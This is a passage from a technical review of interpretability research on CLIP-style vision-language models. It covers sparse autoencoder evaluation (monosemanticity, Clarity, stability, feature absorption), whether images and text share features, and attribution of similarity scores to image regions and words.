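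$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}a_n a_m}$$

(Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. A latent that is inactive for most images could then never score near 1, as some of theirs do, so the sum of the weights must be the actual divisor.)

The SAEs were trained on ImageNet activations from a CLIP ViT-L/14 and had one to 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. The best latent in each of the widest SAEs scored 1.00, while no original neuron scored above 0.01. Average scores were much lower. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.23 for the final embedding, depending on the type and width of the SAE, and never exceeded 0.06 at layer 11. A latent that is active for just two nearly identical pictures can also score 1.00.

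Even an SAE with no more latents than the layer has neurons raised the scores, so extra width is not the only cause. Sparsity had a large effect, at a price in accuracy. These are the results for Matryoshka SAEs on the final embedding:

| Active latents allowed | Variance explained | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

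The comparison with the original neurons is not entirely fair, because part of the SAE's advantage comes from being inactive for most images, whatever its latents represent. Almost every image activates an original neuron moderately, so thousands of unrelated images dominate the neuron's score, even if its top images all show parrots. When Pach and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the original neurons averaged 0.48, close to the average of 0.485 that *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports for pairs of ImageNet images.

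A user study gives the score better support. Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two neurons or latents and asked which set had images that looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

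### What nested dictionaries gain

Zaigrajew and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE, each with 6,144 latents, on the final image embeddings of a ViT-L/14. They used the three million captioned images of CC3M for training and ImageNet for testing. Only one of the two nested versions gives extra weight to the losses for short codes.

| SAE | Active latents per image | Variance unexplained | Dead latents in training | Latents with a clear name |
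|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda=0.003$ | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 0 | 29 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | about 310 | 17.2% | 335 | 238 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | about 610 | 1.1% | 296 | 134 |
| Nested, equal weights | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 22 | 125 |
| Nested, short codes favoured | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 4 | 140 |

(The first column follows from the published shares of zeros. The TopK rows exceed $k$, which suggests that Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the cut-off before measuring.)

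The paper presents the nested SAEs as the best compromise between sparsity and accuracy, but a code with 1,050 active latents is longer than the 768 numbers it is supposed to explain. After training, a nested SAE can be cut down to its strongest latents. With very few latents, it reconstructs slightly worse than a TopK SAE trained for $k=32$, but it soon does better as more are kept. For readable descriptions, these short codes are a better test of the SAE than its near-perfect full reconstruction.

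The last column counts latents that passed three tests against a vocabulary of common caption words. The best word's similarity had to exceed 0.42, it had to be at least twice the runner-up's, and each latent could have only one word. Only 140 of 6,144 latents passed in the better nested SAE. The tests are too strict for a latent that represents blue, because the vocabulary includes "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and the latent would match all three about equally and fail the second test. The tests are also too lenient, because an offset shared by all the words can help a latent pass. Zaigrajew and colleagues found similarities above 0.42 only when they left the SAE's offset $b$ in the text embeddings. When they subtracted it, the highest similarities were 0.15 to 0.2. The modality gap distorts text labels for image directions in a similar way.

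### Local features and what adaptation changes

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained an SAE on activations after layer 11 of 12 in a ViT-B/16, using the class token and all 196 patch tokens. Their PatchSAE has 49,152 latents and uses the L1 penalty. One latent responded to hens and highlighted the hen in pictures with different backgrounds. Others responded to yellow areas, a net, or the printed word "MILK". Many latents that were rarely and weakly active had no recognisable meaning.

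To test whether the latents matter for classification, Lim and colleagues replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. They then switched off the latents that were active in the most patches for each class, and accuracy dropped sharply. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen latents made little difference until the number was large.

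Lim and colleagues used the same SAE to study MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP to a new task by adding a few trainable tokens to both encoders without changing the original weights. Adaptation might make the image encoder detect new features, or it might connect features the encoder already detects to the right classes. For each class, they compared the most active latents before and after adaptation on 11 data sets. On Flowers102, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 88.1%, yet an average of 10.8 of the most active latents per class stayed the same and about 0.01 were new. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where 6.9 stayed the same and 4.1 were new. They conclude that adaptation mostly remaps existing features to classes.

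The design favours this conclusion to some extent. The dictionary comes from the unadapted model, so it has no latent for a direction that only the adapted model uses. Lim and colleagues also counted the patches in which a latent was active, but ignored how strongly it activated. Because MaPLe changes the text encoder too, it can move the class boundaries without changing the image features. The results are good evidence that large gains do not require many new features, but they can't rule out changes in the strength of old ones.

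### Clarity and its blind spots

The most common alternative to the monosemanticity score is Clarity, from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). One collects the $n$ images that activate a latent most, usually 30, embeds them with a separate model, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

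In user studies with more than 200 participants, the SemanticLens measures of interpretability had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments.

High Clarity shows that a latent's top images resemble each other, but not which shared feature the latent responds to. If all 30 show labradors on grass, the latent could represent the breed, the grass or the combination. Low Clarity is also ambiguous. The SemanticLens paper points out that an abstract concept scores low because its examples look unrelated. A latent for "things in groups of three" might be perfectly monosemantic and still score low.

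The average can also hide two separate meanings. Suppose 15 top images show lemons and 15 show church towers, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between them. Clarity is then 0.49, the same as for 30 loosely related images of a single kind. SemanticLens therefore measures polysemanticity separately. It splits the images into two clusters and subtracts the similarity of the clusters' centres from one. *DUNE* (2026), a newer method for separating polysemantic neurons, reports both clarity and polysemanticity.

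Clarity depends on which images it includes. Qin and colleagues, who build sparsity into CLIP's own training, count every image that activates a latent even slightly. Counted this way, two publicly released CLIP SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521 on ImageNet, barely above the 0.485 for arbitrary pairs of images. A latent's top 30 images can look much more coherent than the other images that activate it, as Cammarata's labelling of medium activations already showed for neurons. Neither way of computing Clarity tests whether the model uses the latent.

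### Dead latents and split concepts

In the two released SAEs, only 45% and 41% of the latents were active on ImageNet's training images. Dead latents waste capacity but don't make the remaining ones misleading, and training methods can reduce their number. Under 1% of the latents were dead in the smallest of Zaigrajew and colleagues' nested SAEs. In a version twice as wide, a soft upper limit on activations cut the number of dead latents from 491 to 172.

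Splitting is harder to detect. Suppose "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular directions of length one, and a picture contains both at strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs an activation of only 1.41 to produce the same vector, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a combined labrador latent, and the general dog latent stays inactive for labradors. This is called feature absorption, and someone searching for dogs with the dog latent would miss every labrador.

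*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows the effect on artificial data with known parent and child features. In an ordinary SAE, the parent latents were inactive whenever their children were active. A nested dictionary should help because its smallest part has too few latents to represent each breed separately, so it needs one for dogs in general.

Pach and colleagues tested for such a hierarchy on iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs. They gave a Matryoshka SAE five groups of latents, sized to match the levels of biological classification from kingdom to family. For each latent, they measured the depth in this classification of the most specific category its top images shared. The average depths, from the first group to the last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later groups tended to be more specific, although the second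 was less specific than the first and the third and fourth were nearly equal.

They also report that only 20 of 75 million pairs of latents in one SAE had largely the same top 16 images. Plain duplicates are therefore rare, but splitting could still be common, since a labrador latent and a poodle latent would have no top images in common.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

If an SAE finds the features a model really has, training it again should give the same dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs several times on the same data and changed only the random seed. They paired each direction $D_i$ in one dictionary with a direction in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

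$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\cdot D'_{\pi(i)}$$

They tested four vision models, including SigLIP, and give the fullest results for DINOv2:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

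As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 as meaning that half the concepts reappear and half are new. But the average would be the same if every direction had a match about 57 degrees away, and then hardly any concept would reappear exactly. Either way, a single TopK dictionary is not a reliable list of a model's features.

Their remedy restricts where the directions can lie. They first group the training activations into 32,000 clusters. Each dictionary direction must be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with positive weights that add up to one, plus a small learned deviation. This keeps the dictionary close to real data and barely reduces accuracy. However, some of the stability may come from the initialization, because the published code starts each dictionary at the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting point.

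A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested whether SAEs could recover known objects. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some latent was active exactly when a given object was present. On SigLIP, the TopK SAE was right 82.9% of the time and the relaxed archetypal SAE 95.9%. The gap matters more than it appears to, because a latent that was never active would already be right 56 to 80% of the time.

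### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly. With 20 active latents, Pach and colleagues' SAEs typically left a fifth to a third of the variance unexplained. Researchers usually argue in response that the model still works on the reconstruction. Qin and colleagues found that one of the released SAEs lowered scores on classification benchmarks by only 1 to 2 points. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' tests, a classifier gave the same answer for the original and reconstructed embeddings 93.0% of the time with the TopK SAE at $k=64$, and 98.7% of the time with the nested SAE that favours short codes.

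But these tests mostly involve identifying the object in a picture, so information about attributes, positions or small background details could be missing without much effect on the results. The training loss also gives rare features little weight, because a feature that appears in one picture in 100,000 adds almost nothing to the average error. An SAE may therefore have no latent for such a feature, even if the model represents it clearly.

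Joseph et al. and Dreyer et al. both write an activation as the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error term. If researchers add this error back after changing a latent, the rest of the activation stays the same, so the model doesn't lose accuracy merely because the dictionary is incomplete. The features in the error remain unidentified, so the lack of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

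## Whether images and text share the same features

When an SAE encodes both images and text, a photograph of a baseball game and the caption "a baseball game" often activate different latents, which researchers call the modality split. This could mean that the model has two directions for baseball, one for images and one for text, or that it has a single direction that the SAE splits into two latents.

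### Latents that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, looked for the split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, an autoregressive model that learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions, and gave each latent a modality score:

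$$m_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]$ is the latent's average activation over images and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]$ is its average over captions. A latent that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that only images activate the latent, and 0 means that only captions do.

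Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that "almost all" latents respond to a single modality, but they publish histograms rather than an exact count. In all four models, the histograms have their highest peaks at 0 and 1, with a smaller group of latents around 0.5. When they weight each latent by its average activation, which they call energy, very little of the weight is near 0.5.

Part of this pattern comes from the SAE's training data. Varying the mixture from five images per caption to five captions per image changed the numbers of image latents and text latents. The latents with the most energy stayed much the same, and reappeared when training started from a new random seed. Across five runs on SigLIP 2, stability was 0.92 for the 512 latents with the most energy, which carry about 99% of the total energy, but only 0.16 for all 4,096 latents.

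However, high energy doesn't mean that a latent represents a concept like baseball. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, found that the single-modality latents with the highest energy are nearly copies of each other. In one dictionary, the strongest text-only latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and no two were ever active together. Half the inputs were captions, and these latents together covered 46% of all inputs, so almost every caption activated exactly one of them. These latents mostly mark a vector as text. Both papers use a decoder without an offset, so some latents have to supply the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which are separated by the modality gap. The energy-weighted histograms therefore partly show the same gap again.

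### Bridges between image latents and text latents

If most latents respond to one modality, something must still make a photograph similar to its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for image latent $i$ and text latent $j$:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{img}}\,z_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(D_i\cdot D_j)$$

The average is over matching image-caption pairs, and $D_i$ and $D_j$ are the dictionary directions of the two latents. The score is high if the latents tend to be active for the same image-caption pairs and point in similar directions. If the decoder has no offset, the inner product of a reconstructed image and a reconstructed caption is the sum of $z_i^{\text{img}}z_j^{\text{txt}}(D_i\cdot D_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$, so each bridge score is the contribution of one pair of latents to the average similarity of matching reconstructions.

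One latent often has high scores with several latents of the other type. An image latent for surfboards connects to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions, and a text latent for bananas connects to image latents for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. But a high score doesn't show that two latents help the model choose the right caption. If both are active for nearly every input, they add just as much similarity to wrong pairs as to right ones.

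Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each dictionary direction as a classifier to tell images from captions. Many directions did little better than chance, even though their latents were active for only one modality. The SAE's cut-off can explain this. In an invented example, pictures of surfboards score 0.22 along a direction, captions about surfboards score 0.18, and the latent needs 0.20 to activate. Only the pictures activate it, although the two scores hardly differ. A modality score of 1 is therefore weak evidence that text lacks the feature.

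### A dominance score for CLIP's own coordinates

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, score the coordinates of CLIP's embedding directly, without an SAE. Their modality dominance score for coordinate $d$, averaged over more than 10,000 image-caption pairs, is

$$R(d)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_i^{(d)}|}{|x_i^{(d)}|+|y_i^{(d)}|}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of an image and its caption. Coordinates more than one standard deviation above the average score count as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal. One image-dominant coordinate responded to blue, watery scenes, and one text-dominant coordinate to captions about couples cuddling.

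The researchers tested the labels by deleting coordinates from the embeddings of an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and training classifiers on the rest. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting 426 random ones. Deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for a random deletion. The labelled coordinates therefore mattered more than random ones, as expected, but the differences are small. The counts are also puzzling. They leave only 44 of the 1,024 coordinates as cross-modal, yet the paper calls cross-modal features the majority, and a cut-off of one standard deviation usually leaves about two thirds of the values in the middle.

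In another test, the images that scored highest on CLIP's image-dominant coordinates were less alike than the images that scored highest on its text-dominant coordinates, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. Single coordinates may be the wrong unit to study, since the contrastive loss doesn't tie features to them. An SAE trained on the same embeddings did better on this test.

### Two directions for one concept

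Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that the split starts in the model. They write the embeddings of an image and its caption as

$$x=\Phi z=\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=\Psi z=\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

The photograph and the caption have the same code $z$, so baseball is equally present in both, but its image direction $\phi_i$ may differ from its text direction $\psi_i$.

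Suppose the image and text directions for baseball have a cosine similarity of 0.58. An SAE with a latent for each direction can reconstruct both perfectly. With only one latent, the best single direction lies halfway between them and loses (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%, of the feature's squared length in each modality. An SAE trained only to reconstruct will therefore use two latents if it has enough. Lee and colleagues prove this for very sparse codes and a dictionary with at least twice as many latents as there are concepts. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions, but it tends to merge ones that are close together, which may belong to different concepts.

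To compare the directions, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings. For each of 65 COCO object categories, they chose the image latent that best picked out pictures of the object and the text latent that best picked out captions mentioning it. The average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. The distance was 0.42 for a pair of latents that both responded to baseball and whose activations had a correlation of 0.67.

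Some of this distance is noise from SAE training. When Lee and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same modality, latents with strongly correlated activations were about 0.17 apart. The distance between modalities was 0.56, but it fell to 0.27 for pairs in which both latents were among the 5% most stable across runs. Instability may therefore inflate the average. Stable latents may also represent common concepts, so contrastive training has had more chances to align their directions. In either case, 0.511 is probably too high for the concepts the dictionaries capture best, although a difference remains.

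They also give a proof that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept. The proof assumes that an image and its caption have exactly the same code. But captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the two embeddings would differ even if every shared concept had a single direction. The measured distances are better evidence than the proof.

### Matching separate dictionaries afterwards

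As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose keeping the two SAEs separate and matching their latents after training. They compute the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over matching image-text pairs, find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, and renumber the text latents to match. This doesn't change any of the directions, so reconstruction can't get worse.

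They compared this method with SAEs that encode both modalities, two of which were trained with an extra loss that encourages shared latents. The iso-energy loss, from Dhimoïla and colleagues, is lower when an image and its caption have similar codes. The group-sparse loss adds a penalty of $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for a latent with activation $a$ on the image and $b$ on the caption. If baseball has strength 1 in both, the total penalty is 2 with two separate latents and 1.41 with a shared one. The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/32. Retrieval on COCO and classification on ImageNet were done by comparing the sparse codes instead of the embeddings.

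| Dictionary | Reconstruction error (COCO) | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, iso-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

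Matching image latents to text latents more than doubled retrieval accuracy compared with any single sparse autoencoder. Lee and colleagues also tested more directly whether matched latents represent the same concept. For each of COCO's 80 categories, they chose a text latent, took the direction of its matched image latent, and added that direction to the embeddings of images without the object. Searches with the changed embeddings found pictures of the object more reliably than with the other methods.

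The matches are still far from complete. The assignment paired the two independently chosen latents for 29 of the 65 categories. A single SAE used the same latent for both modalities in 16 categories, or 18 with the iso-energy loss and 5 with the group-sparse loss. One-to-one matching may be too strict. In a comparison with one run per method, a rotation that can mix latents ranked the right caption first 25.5% of the time, against 18.7% for one-to-one matching. Consistent with this, the bridge scores often connect one latent to several.

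### An SAE that rewards shared latents

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a concept both modalities share should have one latent with equal energy in each. They define energy as the average squared activation, so the iso-energy assumption is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_k^2]$$

The aligned SAE adds a small reward to the usual reconstruction loss, proportional to the average cosine similarity between an image's code and its caption's code. The reward is high only if matching images and captions activate the same latents. This is a stricter condition than the assumption that images and captions activate a latent equally strongly, which a set of images and an unrelated set of captions could also satisfy.

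The encoder uses matching pursuit. It finds the dictionary direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts that component, and repeats the search on the remainder 20 times. Each dictionary has eight times as many latents as the embedding has dimensions. A latent counts as shared if between 5% and 95% of its energy comes from images. This range is wide, but the fraction is close to 0, 0.5 or 1 for most latents, so the exact limits matter little.

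In tests on artificial data, an ordinary SAE learned spurious single-modality latents even when each shared concept had practically the same direction in both modalities. On average, its latents' activation patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. When the directions differed, the two SAEs did about equally well (0.83 and 0.81), so the reward had not created false shared latents. A modality split can therefore come from the SAE itself and doesn't show that the directions differ, although Lee and colleagues prove that different directions are enough to produce one.

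On real embeddings, the aligned SAE separates shared latents for colours, objects and actions from single-modality latents for things like badly cropped pictures or captions full of names. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the single-modality latents for CLIP ViT-B/32, the distance between the average image and average text embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04. They say these latents fully explain the modality gap, but the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of embeddings must move to match the other, fell only from 0.68 to 0.36, though some distance would remain even between two samples from the same distribution. Subtracting each modality's mean instead left the Wasserstein distance at 0.69, so the gap involves more than a constant offset.

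Another test used FashionIQ, where each query pairs a picture of a garment with a text describing how the target differs, such as "is not red but blue". Adding the text's whole embedding to the picture's gives a vector unlike any image embedding. With SigLIP 2, a simple classifier could tell these vectors from real image embeddings 99% of the time. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the text's shared latents, that fell to 61%, and retrieval improved by 0.2 to 1.8 points across the six models.

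Lee and colleagues object that forcing two directions into one latent worsens reconstruction. In their analysis of a single concept, the iso-energy loss has no effect until its weight passes a threshold, and then it merges the two directions, which increases the reconstruction error as calculated above for baseball. On real embeddings, the objection clearly applies to the group-sparse loss, which raised the error from 0.090 to 0.105. The iso-energy loss raised it only to 0.091, but it didn't improve retrieval and hardly changed how many categories shared a latent. At that weight, it probably failed to merge most split concepts. In the original experiments, the aligned SAE explained 83.7% of the variance in CLIP ViT-B/32, down from 85.9%, and the drop for the other five models was at most 1.2 points. A much larger weight wouldn't help, because it produces latents that are active for every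 input, which make the codes more similar without representing anything.

### What depends on the dictionary and what on the model

The importance of the shared latents depends on the type of SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained six types on CLIP ViT-B/32. The alignment ratio in the table divides the bridge scores of all pairs that include a shared latent by those of pairs of two single-modality latents. Recall lost is the drop, in percentage points, in how often the right match ranks first among 256 candidates after the single-modality latents are removed.

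| SAE | Ratio, small dictionary | Recall lost | Ratio, large dictionary | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 13.4 | 1.71 | −2.4 |
| JumpReLU (ReLU with a learned threshold) | 0.96 | 6 | 1.41 | 2.8 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 5 | 1.77 | 2.4 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 5 | 2.71 | 8.9 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 22 | 1.13 | 13 |
| Matching pursuit, aligned | 4.23 | 12 | 2.69 | 5.2 |

(The small dictionaries have 8 times as many latents as dimensions and about 20 active at once, the large ones 64 times as many and about 50 active.)

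Alignment clearly improves the matching pursuit SAE, but an ordinary TopK SAE still loses less recall than the aligned one at both sizes. Part of the benefit may come from correcting a weakness of matching pursuit. This could also explain why the same alignment loss helped so little when Lee and colleagues added it to a TopK SAE.

The results also vary with the model, even when the SAE is the same. These are the figures for small matching-pursuit dictionaries:

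| Model | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, aligned | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

Alignment raises the ratio more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32. In the other models the increase is between 1.6 and 3.9 times, although the paper reports a more than tenfold increase across models. CLIP ViT-B/32 is also the only model in which removing the single-modality latents seriously harms performance on these web images. On COCO, removing them from the aligned SAE lowered every model's score by 3 to 10 points.

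Larger models seem to need separate dictionaries for images and text less. With separate dictionaries, Lee and colleagues raised the rate at which the right caption came first from 6.1% to 16.0% in CLIP ViT-B/32, but only from 26.5% to 27.4% in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which is within the variation between runs. On ImageNet, a single SAE did better for the OpenCLIP model, with 50.9% against 42.4% for separate dictionaries. But even image and text latents with strongly correlated activations pointed in measurably different directions in the ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP and OpenCLIP, and in a large SigLIP 2.

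## Tracing one similarity score to image regions, words, features and training examples

A sparse autoencoder can list the features in an embedding, but the list doesn't explain why a particular photograph and caption got a high similarity score. Researchers have tried to explain such scores using image regions, pairs of regions and words, the model's internal features, and the training pairs from which it learned the association. An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong, so it needs a faithfulness test, which checks whether the score depends on what the explanation identifies.

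### Heat maps over the image

The simplest heat map uses the patch vectors that CLIP normally discards after the last layer. One maps each patch vector into the joint embedding space, scales it to length one and takes its inner product with the text embedding. The inner products, arranged in a grid and stretched over the image, should show where the model detected what the text names.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that these maps tend to highlight the background instead. They measured the average value on the object minus the average elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. For a ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the difference was −19.9.

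CLIP's loss uses only the class token's final vector, so training doesn't force a patch's final vector to describe that patch. Li and colleagues trace the reversal to the attention steps. In each step, every position produces a query, a key and a value, and the model compares queries with keys to get the weights for mixing the values. In the last layer, this comparison often linked patches on the object to patches in the background. The maps also had bright spots in irrelevant places, and an empty text produced nearly the same spots, so they can't depend on the text's meaning.

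Their method, CLIP Surgery, changes how the map is computed and needs no further training. From layer 7 on, a second path runs alongside the original one, with attention weights that come from comparing values with values:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})\,V$$

Here $V$ holds the values of all positions and $s$ is a scaling factor. Each patch now attends mostly to patches that resemble it. The second path adds up these attention outputs and leaves out the MLPs. Finally, the method subtracts what the maps for different texts have in common. If there is only one text, it subtracts the map for an empty prompt instead.

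On VOC, the contrast rose from −19.9 to 41.6, and the overlap between the map and the object's outline rose from 17.4% to 55.8%. On another data set, changing the attention in only the last layer raised the contrast from −16.7 to 29.1, close to the full method's 34.3.

These scores measure how well a map matches outlines that people drew, not how faithfully it shows what the model used. An older method in the comparison inverts the original map, which raised the overlap from 17.8% to 41.2% for a ResNet-50 on VOC without adding any knowledge of how the model works. If CLIP recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and get a poor score. CLIP Surgery also reads its map from a path that the model doesn't use to compute the similarity, so its values don't add up to the similarity score, unlike the contributions in the patch and head decomposition. It locates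 objects well, but the test doesn't show whether the similarity score depended on them.

### Why separate attributions are not enough

A heat map also can't show which word a region matched. Suppose that a photograph has two regions, a caption has two words, and the similarity is the sum of four contributions. The table shows two models with invented numbers, the second in brackets:

| | "dog" | "beach" | Total for the region |
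|---|---|---|---|
| Dog region | 0.14 (0.04) | −0.02 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Beach region | −0.02 (0.08) | 0.10 (0.00) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Total for the word | 0.12 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.20 (0.20) |

The first model matches the dog with "dog" and the beach with "beach", while the second mostly matches the dog with "beach" and the beach with "dog". Each region and each word has the same total in both models, so a first-order method, which gives each region and each word a single number, can't distinguish the models.

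Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive the entries of such a table for real encoders. Let $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$ be the similarity of image $a$ and caption $b$. As neutral reference inputs, take a black image $r_a$ and a caption of padding tokens $r_b$. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

$$\big(g(a)-g(r_a)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r_b)\big)=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

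The first bracket is the change in the image embedding as the input moves from the black image to the photograph. Moving in a straight line and adding up the slopes along the way splits this change among the input's entries. For coordinate $k$ of the embedding,

$$g_k(a)-g_k(r_a)=\sum_i (a-r_a)_i\,J^a_{ki},\qquad J^a_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\big(r_a+\alpha(a-r_a)\big)\,d\alpha$$

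The caption's bracket splits in the same way. Putting both sums into the product gives one number for every pair of an image entry $i$ and a text entry $j$:

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

This works because each encoder processes only its own input, so each integral involves only one encoder. The $A_{ij}$ add up to the four-term expression above, apart from a small error because each integral is approximated in 50 steps. Moeller and colleagues treat that sum as the similarity itself by assuming that the three terms with a reference input are close to zero. That assumption is doubtful for CLIP, which usually gives even unrelated images and captions a positive similarity, so the attributions may leave part of the score unexplained.

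### Testing the matches between objects and phrases

Moeller and colleagues apply the formula to each encoder's second-to-last layer and sum over the entries of each vector, which leaves one number for each pair of patch and token. In one test, they delete patches in order of attribution and plot the similarity as it falls. A smaller area under the curve means a faster fall. On OpenAI's model, the area was 16.3 with their method, 20.5 with a random order and 20.3 with the best alternative method. When they deleted words instead, InteractionLIME, which fits a simpler model to altered copies of the inputs, did about as well as their method.

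They also selected the words for an object and checked whether the patch with the highest attribution lay inside the hand-drawn box around it. On COCO, it did in 79.0% of cases for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and in 63.3% for an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning on COCO raised the OpenCLIP model's figure to 83.2%. The attribution method did not change, so many of the earlier misses probably came from the model. Results varied widely between objects in the LAION model, where on average 92% of the positive attribution for "sheep" fell inside the box, but only 7% for "snowboard".

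Many attributions were negative. In images with two different objects, the attribution between a phrase and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the attribution between the phrase and the other object was negative in 65.6%. A mismatch can therefore lower the similarity score. Replacing an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one lowered the score in 95.2% of a small hand-made set of COCO examples and in 89.1% of automatically generated ones. It also lowered the attribution to the object's bounding box in 95.2% of the hand-made examples and 74.1% of the generated ones.

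The error analysis covered objects with less than a fifth of the positive attribution inside the box, about 200 for each of three models. About half were in scenes where the same things usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. One likely reason is that a model can match captions about bats using the rest of the baseball scene, without learning which part of the picture is the bat. The other cases involved partly hidden objects, unusual scenes, real misidentifications, and attributions that spread slightly beyond the box.

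But a low score here could mean either that the attribution is wrong or that it correctly shows the model relying on context. Deletion tests the attribution more directly, though it creates images unlike any in training. Both tests also treat a patch vector near the end of the network as representing only the pixels at that position, although attention has already mixed in information from other positions.

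### Masking both inputs

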